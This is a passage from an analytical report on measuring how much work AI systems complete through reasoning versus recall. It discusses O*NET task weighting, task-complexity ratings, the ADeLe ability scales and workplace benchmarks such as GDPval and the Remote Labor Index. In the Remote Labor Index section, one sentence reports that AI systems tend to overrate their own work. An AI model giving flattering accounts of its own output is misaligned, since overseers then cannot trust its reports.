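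Both sets of weights can badly undercount rare, difficult work. O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes, so the formula treats every occurrence as equally long. Suppose an accountant spends ten minutes a day on routine emails, or about 43 hours a year, and three weeks a year, or 120 hours, restructuring a client's business. The restructuring takes about 73% of the combined hours, but the formula counts 260 occurrences of the emails and one of the restructuring, so it gives the restructuring a weight of only 0.4%. If most of the accountant's reasoning goes into the restructuring, the estimate leaves out nearly all of that reasoning.

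Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to infrequent "deep work", and they tested how much task durations matter. When they assumed that every non-routine task takes twice as long as a routine one, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares. When they assumed five times as long, they explained 56%. The results are fairly reassuring for ordinary tasks but less informative about rare projects, because the test lengthened all non-routine tasks by the same factor, whether people do them daily or yearly. In the accountant's case, the two durations differ by a factor of 720.

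Weighting by wages doesn't fix this, because the method spreads an occupation's pay over its tasks in proportion to the same shares. An hour that a surgeon spends dictating notes costs as much as an hour spent operating. Wages also miss much of the value of discoveries, which other people can often use without paying the discoverer. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Erdil and Barnett, argues that research matters less than many people in AI believe. It estimates that spending on labour in general is about 20 times spending on research and development labour, and that research and development produced about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988. By these figures, research would get about 5% of the weight if tasks counted by pay and perhaps 20% if they counted by their contribution to growth, though some of the 20% is due to equipment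 and not to researchers' thinking.

The right weights depend on the purpose. Labour time suits questions about how people spend their working lives, and wages suit questions about what employers pay for. Rare, high-value work is better reported separately, because it would barely affect the total under either weighting.

### How much of a research job is abstract reasoning

Once the tasks have weights, someone has to judge how much thought each one needs. Erdil and Barnett used a yes-or-no rating for the 14 tasks they list from O*NET for medical scientists. They asked whether a person could do each task using only abstract reasoning, meaning linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. They guessed that the answer was yes for 6 of the 14 tasks, but for only one of the five most important. Weighting the tasks by O*NET's importance scores lowers the share only from 43% to 40%.

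The count is useful evidence that even scientific jobs involve a lot besides thinking at a desk, but the 43% figure doesn't measure how much of a scientist's work is reasoning. One of the six tasks counted is teaching medical principles to students, and a teacher who has given the same lecture for years may be doing it largely from memory. Planning studies of disease may need more reasoning than any other task on the list, but Epoch AI leaves it out because it counts a task only if abstract reasoning is enough to complete it. Planning a study also takes coordination with other people and knowledge of the laboratory.

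The essay also reports using GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need physical presence. Again, much of the work needed more than abstract reasoning. This sorting suits the essay's question of what an AI system must be able to do before it can replace a researcher. It is less suited to estimating R, which requires knowing how much reasoning a task involves even when it involves other things too.

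### Rating tasks from C0 to C4

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga have published a finer scale and applied it to all of O*NET. They rated each task's cognitive complexity from C0 to C4, and separately rated how much physical action it requires and how far rules or laws restrict the use of AI. To deal with combined tasks, they rated each task once for every detailed work activity that O*NET lists under it. This turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs across 923 occupations. For example, they rated the heating engineer's diagnosis C2 and the repair C1.

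The cognitive scale relies on what they call a manual test, which asks what an instruction manual for the task could contain:

- **C0, self-evident.** A manual would be absurd, because what to do is obvious. A professor typing grades into a computer system is at this level.
- **C1, procedural.** Someone could write a complete manual, and a worker who followed it would get the best result. A lawyer filling in a standard form to ask a court for more time is doing C1 work.
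- **C2, contextual judgement.** A manual can offer guidelines, but the worker has to weigh things up, and two workers may produce different results that are equally good. Grading students' papers is an example.
- **C3, expert synthesis.** The manual can only say to consult a specialist. A capable generalist with a good reference book still couldn't get the right answer. Drafting a legal brief falls here.
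- **C4, discovery.** No manual exists, because the worker is writing it, for instance by developing a method that others in the field will adopt.

Three language models rated the tasks: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received the same 5,200 words of instructions, with definitions and worked examples, and a profile of the occupation. The instructions included a warning against rating a task highly just because a prestigious profession does it, so the professor's data entry gets C0. For each pair, a model had to write out its reasoning before choosing a level.

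When the three models disagreed about a pair, each model read the reasoning from the first round and rated the pair again. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga then took the majority rating, which settled all three ratings for 98.5% of the pairs. For the rest, they used the rating from the model that had agreed most often with the others. A complete run cost less than $100, so other researchers can afford to repeat it.

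To find out how much work falls at each level, they multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the fraction of time its workers spend on each task. The employment figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the time fractions are estimated from O*NET's ratings of each task's frequency, importance and relevance. These fractions are rough too, because Bouquet and Sheffi found that weights based on importance or relevance match their own frequency-based shares only moderately well.

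The table gives the results as percentages of all US labour time. "Fully digital" work requires no physical action beyond using a computer, and the totals beside its figures include it. Rounding affects the sums slightly.

| Level | All labour time | Fully digital part |
|---|---|---|
| C0, self-evident | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| C1, procedural | 44.6% | 15.3% |
| C2, contextual judgement | 42.7% | 27.9% |
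| C3, expert synthesis | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| C4, discovery | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | 48.9% |

About 87% of labour time is at C1 or C2, so an estimate of how much thought tasks need depends mostly on those two levels. Work at C2 or above takes up 49% of all labour time but about 65% of fully digital time, so an estimate limited to what people do at a computer would start from a more demanding set of tasks. It would also leave out C2 work that isn't fully digital, which takes up nearly 15% of labour time and could include a nurse at the bedside judging whether a patient is getting worse.

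The 0.1% at C4 averages about two hours per worker in a 2,080-hour working year, though most workers spend no time on discovery and a few spend a lot. With these weights, R would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point even if an AI system made every discovery in the economy by reasoning.

### How far to trust the ratings

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga acknowledge that language models lack the knowledge people gain by doing a job, and that three models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. To check consistency, the researchers ran the whole procedure three times on 420 tasks. Any two runs gave the same cognitive rating about 86% of the time. That is good enough for a rough distribution, but around one task in seven would change level if somebody repeated the procedure.

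Other work also suggests that such ratings are fairly consistent. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score 19,000 O*NET tasks on properties such as how much unwritten know-how they need, and found correlations above 0.8 between the scores of different reasoning models. But models can agree with each other and still be wrong about the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga compared their results with four outside datasets: earlier ratings of exposure to AI, two kinds of licensing record, and deaths at work. None of these measures how much thought a task needs, so the C levels have had no real outside test. Physical requirements alone predicted the earlier exposure ratings, and adding the cognitive rating didn't improve the prediction.

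Workers could check the models' levels. Ratings of a few hundred tasks by people who do them would show whether the levels are about right or consistently too high or too low. A bookkeeper needs no knowledge of AI to say whether a manual could cover the month-end accounts. This check therefore avoids the objection of Putka and colleagues, who doubt that people can judge AI's effect on jobs because those who know the job often don't know AI, and vice versa.

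The most common disagreement on the cognitive scale is between C1 and C2. It accounts for 47% of the disagreements, or 4,277 task-activity pairs, which is 18% of all the pairs rated. Another 24% of the disagreements are between C2 and C3. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga are not very worried about disagreements between C1 and C2, because they consider both levels within reach of current AI and their aim is to measure where AI can save time.

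The line between C1 and C2 matters most for splitting work into reasoning and recall. C1 covers familiar procedures, which can count as either, while C2 covers work that takes more than following a procedure. If the disputed pairs take up an average amount of time, they cover about 18% of labour time. Depending on how one settles them, the share of work at C2 or above could lie anywhere in a range 18 percentage points wide that includes the published 49%.

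It is also unclear whether the levels measure reasoning. The test for C2 is whether two workers would produce different results, but two people writing a thank-you letter will choose different words without much reasoning. A complicated tax calculation has one correct answer and could come with a complete manual, so it belongs at C1, even though the person doing it may have to follow dozens of steps that all depend on the client's circumstances. Treating C2 and above as reasoning and everything below as recall would probably misclassify both tasks.

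C3 has a different weakness. A task reaches this level when a generalist with a good reference book would fail, but the generalist may lack experience rather than reasoning ability. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga themselves argue that much professional judgement consists of recognising a situation from accumulated cases. They say a doctor may see a few thousand patients in a career, and an experienced heating technician may meet a few hundred distinct kinds of fault. Chase and Simon found something similar in chess, where the master's advantage came largely from stored patterns.

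An AI system trained on millions of case histories could recognise far more cases than any doctor, so it might complete a C3 diagnosis mostly by recall. It might still have to reason about a C2 task such as rearranging a small firm's delivery schedule after two drivers call in sick, because nobody has written about that firm's drivers and customers. The 6.4% of labour time at C3 and C4 is therefore not a minimum for R, even if AI systems complete all of it. The scale is still useful for choosing a balanced sample of tasks to test, but it doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard because they need knowledge from tasks that are hard because they need reasoning. That would take a separate score for each, and O*NET partly does this by rating the abilities, skills and knowledge that each occupation requires. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) explain in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*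 that O*NET scores every item for its importance to the job and for the level of proficiency the job demands. But these scores describe whole occupations, so they can't show which of a doctor's tasks need reasoning and which need knowledge.

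## Scoring tasks and AI systems on the same ability scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method that separately rates how much reasoning and how much knowledge a test question requires. Neither O*NET nor the C0 to C4 job ratings separate the two for single tasks. ADeLe also scores AI models on the same scales, so a researcher can compare what a question demands with what a model can do. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

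### From rubrics to ability scores

The method starts with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating a question from 0 to 5. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people think. The remaining two cover things that make a question harder without requiring any particular ability. These are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, and volume, which rises with the time a competent person would need to answer it.

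Each level comes with three examples. In the rubric for logical reasoning, naming the capital of Austria is level 0 and saying which day follows Monday is level 1. Level 3 covers deductions that combine several statements, such as concluding that not every pet is furry from the facts that some people keep snakes as pets, snakes are reptiles, and reptiles have no fur. Level 5 also includes anything harder.

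Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. The questions cover law school entrance exams, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics, among other areas. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each one. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the agreed levels, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

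Single ratings can still be far off. The supplement to the Nature version (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the question "What are the results of fertilization?", which the human raters gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4. The human raters may have counted biology as a natural science.

The next step is to run a model on all the questions and see how its success rate changes with demand. For each ability, the researchers leave out any question that makes a higher demand on something else. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

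$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - \theta)}},$$

where $P(d)$ is the chance of success at demand level $d$, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $\theta$ is the model's ability. When $d = \theta$ the chance is exactly one half, so a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each level-5 question to the test would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability score at 4.3. This stability is the main advantage of ability scores over ordinary benchmark scores, which depend on how many hard questions the test's designers included.

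A model's score on one ability can partly reflect other abilities. The filter removes questions that demand more of another ability but keeps those that demand just as much, so a level-4 logic question may also need level-4 mathematical knowledge. A model's logic score can therefore be low partly because it lacks knowledge. Scores above 5 are also unreliable, because the battery has few very hard questions and the researchers make the curve approach zero at level 20, far beyond any data.

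### Two questions with opposite demands

One question in the battery describes a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones. She has mid-back pain and wants to take fewer painkillers, and the question asks which of ten manual techniques is most appropriate for her spine. GPT-4o and the human raters both scored the question's demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 5. Someone who knows what each technique does to weakened bone has little left to work out, so suppose the question's demand for logical reasoning is 1.

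The rubric for logical reasoning gives this puzzle as an example of level 4. A producer is recording seven albums, F, G, H, J, K, L and M, one after another. F must be second and J can't be last. G and H can't be next to each other, H must come before L, and L must come before M. Which of four orders is possible?

- F, K, G, L, H, J, M
- G, F, H, K, L, J, M
- G, F, H, K, L, M, J
- K, F, G, H, J, L, M

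The second order meets every condition. The first fails because F isn't second, the third because J is last, and the fourth because G is next to H. Solving this takes no knowledge of music, so we can suppose that its demand for specialist knowledge is 0.

Now take two invented models. The large one has an ability of 5.5 in applied sciences and 3 in logic. The small one, which has had reasoning training, has 4 in applied sciences and 5 in logic. With $k = 2$, and counting only each question's main demand, the formula gives these chances of success:

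| | Medical question | Album puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 73% | 12% |
| Small reasoning model | 12% | 88% |

The two models would get similar marks on a test split equally between the two kinds of question, but they would be useful for quite different work. For actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues use all 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong.

### Size, reasoning training and prediction

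The study tested 15 models, from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Within families of similar models, larger ones knew more, although the gain between the two largest was small. Reasoning models did much better in logic and quantitative reasoning. They also did better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other people's thoughts, though the last result rests on only about 300 questions.

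The study includes a real pair roughly like the invented one above. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model by training an existing small model on the output of its much larger model R1. The resulting model got 69.8% of all the questions right, slightly more than Llama-3.1-405B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters and got 68.3%. These totals don't show that small models of this kind scored lower on knowledge and higher on reasoning.

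The models differ in their training text and makers as well as in size, and the study didn't switch written reasoning on and off in the same model. Its results therefore don't establish that recall comes from a model's size and reasoning from its reasoning training. Gekhman and colleagues did compare the same model with and without written reasoning, and found that it helped with simple facts too. Some of o1's success on knowledge questions could therefore come from written steps helping it remember.

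Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the study, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

The 2025 version of the study instead measures how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows that the predictions get worse as the questions become less like those used to build the predictor.

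| Questions to predict | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Tasks not used to build the predictor | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks not used to build it | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The drop for o1 is a concern for predicting success on office work, which differs from exam questions even more than benchmarks differ from each other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a shortage of varied and very hard questions. If they are right, adding such questions to the battery would help.

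### Why tests of reasoning disagree

Researchers have long argued over whether language models can reason, and both sides can cite test results. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on some tests labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on others. In the supplement, for example, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model was close to perfect on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half.

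The demand ratings explain much of this. The table summarises them for tests that people have used in the argument.

| Test | Reasoning demand | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | about 1 | few |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | low | few |
| MATH500 (mathematical problem-solving) | mostly 2–3 | mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | around 3 | specialist knowledge, at the highest levels |
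| OlymMATH Easy | mostly 3, some 4 | mathematical knowledge, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Hard | mostly 4, a few 5 | mathematical knowledge, atypicality |
| USAMO 2025 (full olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | mathematical knowledge, length |

A fall from 62% to 13% doesn't take a large change in demand. With $k = 3$ in the formula above, raising the demand by 0.8 of a level would be enough. On OlymMATH the model is near its limit, where the curve is steepest. So people who said in 2022 that models could reason, citing their success on school problems, and people who said in 2025 that they couldn't, citing their failure at olympiad proofs, were partly describing different levels of the same scale.

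Developers often cite GPQA Diamond scores as evidence of reasoning, but the benchmark is harder than the main GPQA set because it needs more specialist knowledge. Its reasoning demands are, if anything, slightly lower. A rising score would probably be better evidence about M, the share of work done by recall, than about R.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at moderate sizes but failed on the biggest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that the bigger puzzles mostly demand more volume and hardly any more reasoning.

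This reply depends on how reasoning is defined. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs take at least 7 moves and ten take 1,023, by the same simple rule. If reasoning means finding the rule, ten discs require no more of it than three. If it means carrying out steps that each depend on the last, ten discs require far more, and a model that loses track halfway has failed at reasoning. The definition also matters for ordinary work, because a complicated tax return can have dozens of easy steps that depend on one another.

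The levels where these models failed are also out of date. The most accurate of the 15 was o1, and a later OpenAI model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, a problem that would surely rate at least level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would split the current level 5 questions into finer levels. Without it, the scale would put a hard competition problem and a research breakthrough at the same level.

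### What a demand rating leaves open

A high rating for logical reasoning means that a question requires a lot of reasoning from someone who doesn't already know the answer, but it doesn't show whether a model knew the answer. In the rubric for identifying relevant information, the level 5 examples include a riddle and a cryptic crossword clue. Fascendini and colleagues found that some models could recite many riddles from the internet almost word for word. A model that answered a riddle this way would get credit on ADeLe for an ability it hadn't used.

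The rubric for logical reasoning also counts any matching and applying of rules, procedures or algorithms as logical reasoning, even when the procedure is familiar. It places calculating a standard deviation at level 1 and finding the characteristic polynomial of a three-by-three matrix at level 3. Both tasks apply textbook methods to new numbers, so they belong on the reasoning side only under the high value of $a_i$, which counts familiar procedures as reasoning.

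Atypicality comes closest to testing for recall, because a model can't have stored an answer that has never appeared anywhere. But GPT-4o rates it from the wording of the question, without searching any model's training text. In the battery, atypicality also tends to rise with the other demands, so a model that fails at hard questions may have reached the limit of its reasoning or may have fewer remembered solutions to draw on. The hard half of OlymMATH was slightly more atypical than the easy half, although Zhou and colleagues don't think this explains the fall in the scores.

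Treating a high reasoning rating as a high $a_i$ would be a mistake when estimating R. The ratings are better suited to choosing test questions. A tester could pick familiar and new questions with the same reasoning and knowledge ratings, then see whether the model does worse on the new ones. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites researchers to apply the rubrics to other benchmarks, which could include samples of real work. Researchers would need the full materials for each piece of work, because a one-line O*NET task doesn't contain enough detail to rate.

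### Ten human abilities and one overall score

The knowledge and reasoning scores from *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) belong to a set of ten, which add up to a percentage. A total of 100% would mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give these scores:

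| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 a total of 58%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so newer models appear to have no official score.

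The reasoning score covers five kinds of problem. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what another person knows. It got half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and none for adaptation (inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt). In general knowledge, GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and GPT-5 added one of the two points for culture.

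Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, seven came from reasoning and only one from knowledge. This fits the view that recent progress has been mainly in reasoning, but the knowledge score had little room to rise. That score covers only what a well-educated adult knows, so it would not reflect a model's growing knowledge of tax law or rare diseases.

Some of a model's reasoning and recall is scored outside these two rows. The mathematics score combines knowledge with skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced problems also need on-the-spot reasoning. Retrieval has its own row, in which GPT-5 got 4 out of 6 for producing ideas and words fluently and 0 out of 4 for not making facts up. Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they can't retrieve, which also suggests that storage and retrieval should be scored separately.

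One objection to the overall score is that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. The effect is easy to see with a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} x_j^{\,p} \right)^{1/p},$$

where $x_j$ is the score for ability $j$ as a fraction of its maximum. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ penalise weak abilities more heavily. For the GPT-5 scores in the table, $p = 1$ gives 57% and $p = 0.5$ gives 49%. As $p$ approaches 0 the result falls to zero, because GPT-5 has no points for storing new memories. A coherence-based score, which penalises this kind of unevenness, comes to about 24% for GPT-5.

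Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

An estimate of how much work AI completes should use the system's weakest ability among those each task requires. This is closer than either kind of average to how ADeLe explains failures. A bookkeeping task that needs both knowledge and reasoning will fail if the system lacks either, so the ordinary average is too lenient. A measure that penalises every weakness is too strict, because it would count a poor ear for music against the system even though bookkeeping doesn't need one.

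### The OECD's comparison of AI with jobs

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, directly compares AI abilities with the requirements of occupations. It introduces an AI Capability Gap index, which is lower when current AI is closer to what an occupation needs. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the index's nine domains. Problem-solving is one, and knowledge shares another with learning and memory. The other seven are language, creativity, social interaction, vision, manipulation, robotic intelligence, and critical thinking together with metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking.

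Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people or complex decisions have larger gaps. The small gap for food preparation and serving is surprising, since robots do little kitchen work. These jobs may require only modest ability in most of the nine domains, which would keep the total small even if the gap in manipulation is large.

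These results are totals for groups of occupations, so they can't show whether office work is close to what current AI can do because of what AI knows or because of how well it solves problems. Separate figures for the two domains would help only partly, because the knowledge domain also includes learning and memory. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, GPT-5 gets 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for storing anything new. A single rating for the whole domain would hide how good the system is at recall.

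The index is only as current as the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, the ratings of what AI systems can do that it builds on. AI systems' reasoning has improved quickly, so the gap for problem-solving is probably among the first to go out of date.

The OECD says the index measures potential exposure to AI and doesn't predict job losses. According to Digital Watch, future work may extend it from occupations to individual tasks. That would make it much more useful for estimating R, especially if it had separate results for problem-solving and knowledge.

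## Measuring how much of the work AI systems complete

Ability scores suggest which tasks an AI system should be able to do. To find out what it actually completes, researchers have to give it the tasks and have somebody judge the results. That produces the success rates $s_i$, and adding them up with the task weights gives

$$\sum_i w_i s_i = R + M,$$

the share of work the system completes by either route. If the system can look things up while it works, the sum also includes L, the share due to lookup.

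In three studies of realistic work, the best models available in autumn 2025 had success rates of about 70%, 48% and 2.5%.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

The 70% comes from the broadest of the three studies, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which was done at MIT. The researchers started with 18,786 task statements from O*NET and had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which left 11,768. A statement such as "Create project status presentations" is too vague for anyone to carry out, so GPT-5 wrote specific versions of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The researchers dropped 232 tasks because GPT-5 couldn't produce enough usable versions of them.

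In one version, which would take a person about five minutes, a restaurant's till has broken. A waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five, with different taxes on food and alcohol, half-price starters, a free plate of nachos and a gift card. Another version, which would take a person a week, is to plan a nine-month programme to train future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, on a budget of $150,000.

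For each version, five of 41 language models wrote an answer of up to 700 words. People in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers, and they weren't told that AI wrote them. They first confirmed that the version was realistic and typical of the task, then scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means that the manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, repetitive scores and similar problems. They ended up with 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

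The table shows how the results depend on the standard. The last column is a rough conversion to all O*NET tasks. It is each success rate multiplied by 61%, the proportion of tasks that remained after the screening, so the excluded tasks count as failures.

| Standard, with no edits needed | Share of answers | Share of all O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 37% |
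| At least average quality | 49.7% | 31% |
| Superior quality | 27.0% | 17% |

Even the last column overstates how much of the work the models can do, because most of the tasks in the sample are only partly text-based and the models had to do only the text part. This also explains the odd result that installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of occupations, 69.0%, and legal work had the lowest, 49.8%. The models produced only the written part of a repairer's job, and nobody checked whether the equipment worked afterwards.

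Differences between occupations are also less certain than the overall average. In a preliminary version from March 2026, based on 17,205 ratings, Mertens and colleagues reported a wider range, from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation and repair. Only 120 of those were for installation and repair, and the range narrowed as more ratings came in.

### Long tasks and newer models

One might expect success to fall sharply on longer tasks, since there is more to get wrong. In this study it fell only slowly. If $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted for minimally sufficient answers is

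$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} T)}}.$$

This gives 68% for a ten-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours). Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found a slope about four times as steep on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that those tasks usually have a definite right answer, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

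The 700-word limit may be another reason. A training specialist who spends a week designing a programme would normally produce much more than that. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks, and they note that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. They are right if the judges marked down thin answers. But if the judges accepted a good outline as the finished job, the limit made long tasks easier, and the success rates for them are too high.

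The 60% average is also out of date. The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and some were small or old even then, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues found that the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. (In the March version, the rise was from about 50% to 65%, on tasks of three to four hours.) If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the success rate on the hour-and-a-half tasks would be about 78% at the end of 2026.

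Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 for minimally sufficient work. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Results on the other two tests have risen much faster than this trend, so it may not be an upper bound.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The AI system gets the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

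The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes several of the projects. In one, a client wants a new 3D model and photorealistic images of an existing engagement ring, with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did this much better than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded and the result still wasn't of professional quality. In another project, a client wants a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was misshapen and had no textures.

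When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Choosing a different leading model can halve an estimate of R + M for this kind of work, so the estimate has to name the system.

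Some of the early rise came from better working conditions rather than better models. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. The critic helped because AI systems tend to overrate their own work. A system in everyday use may have none of this help, and would then probably succeed less often.

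Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. It adjusted the judge until the results matched the human ones for four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators found 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for following progress. But using its scores to estimate R + M would be badly misleading, because that estimate needs the actual success rate. Catching the fake bathroom picture, for example, meant opening the 3D file and looking at it, and AI judges are weak at operating the kind of software this requires.

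### GDPval

The 48% comes from *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks from real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks come with reference files, and the answers can be documents, slides, spreadsheets or diagrams. Experts compare each answer with a professional's, and the score reflects how often they judge the model's to be as good or better.

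TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the first results, from September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 38.8%. The older GPT-4o scored 12.4%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

Newer versions of GDPval are harder to use for this estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested on it, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, but that lead doesn't tell us its success rate. The research company Artificial Analysis has built a separate test on the original tasks. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains that this test compares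 models mainly with one another and uses human work to anchor the scale. The test also lets models browse the web, so some of their successes may belong to L.

### Why the results are so far apart

Much of the difference between the latest figures arises because the studies tested models of different ages. The table therefore also gives each study's best result for models available in autumn 2025.

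| Study | What the AI produces | Standard | Autumn 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Text of up to 700 words | Usable without edits | just over 70% | same |
| GDPval | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | As good as a professional's | 47.6% | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | As good as a professional's | 2.5% | 41.3% (November 2026) |

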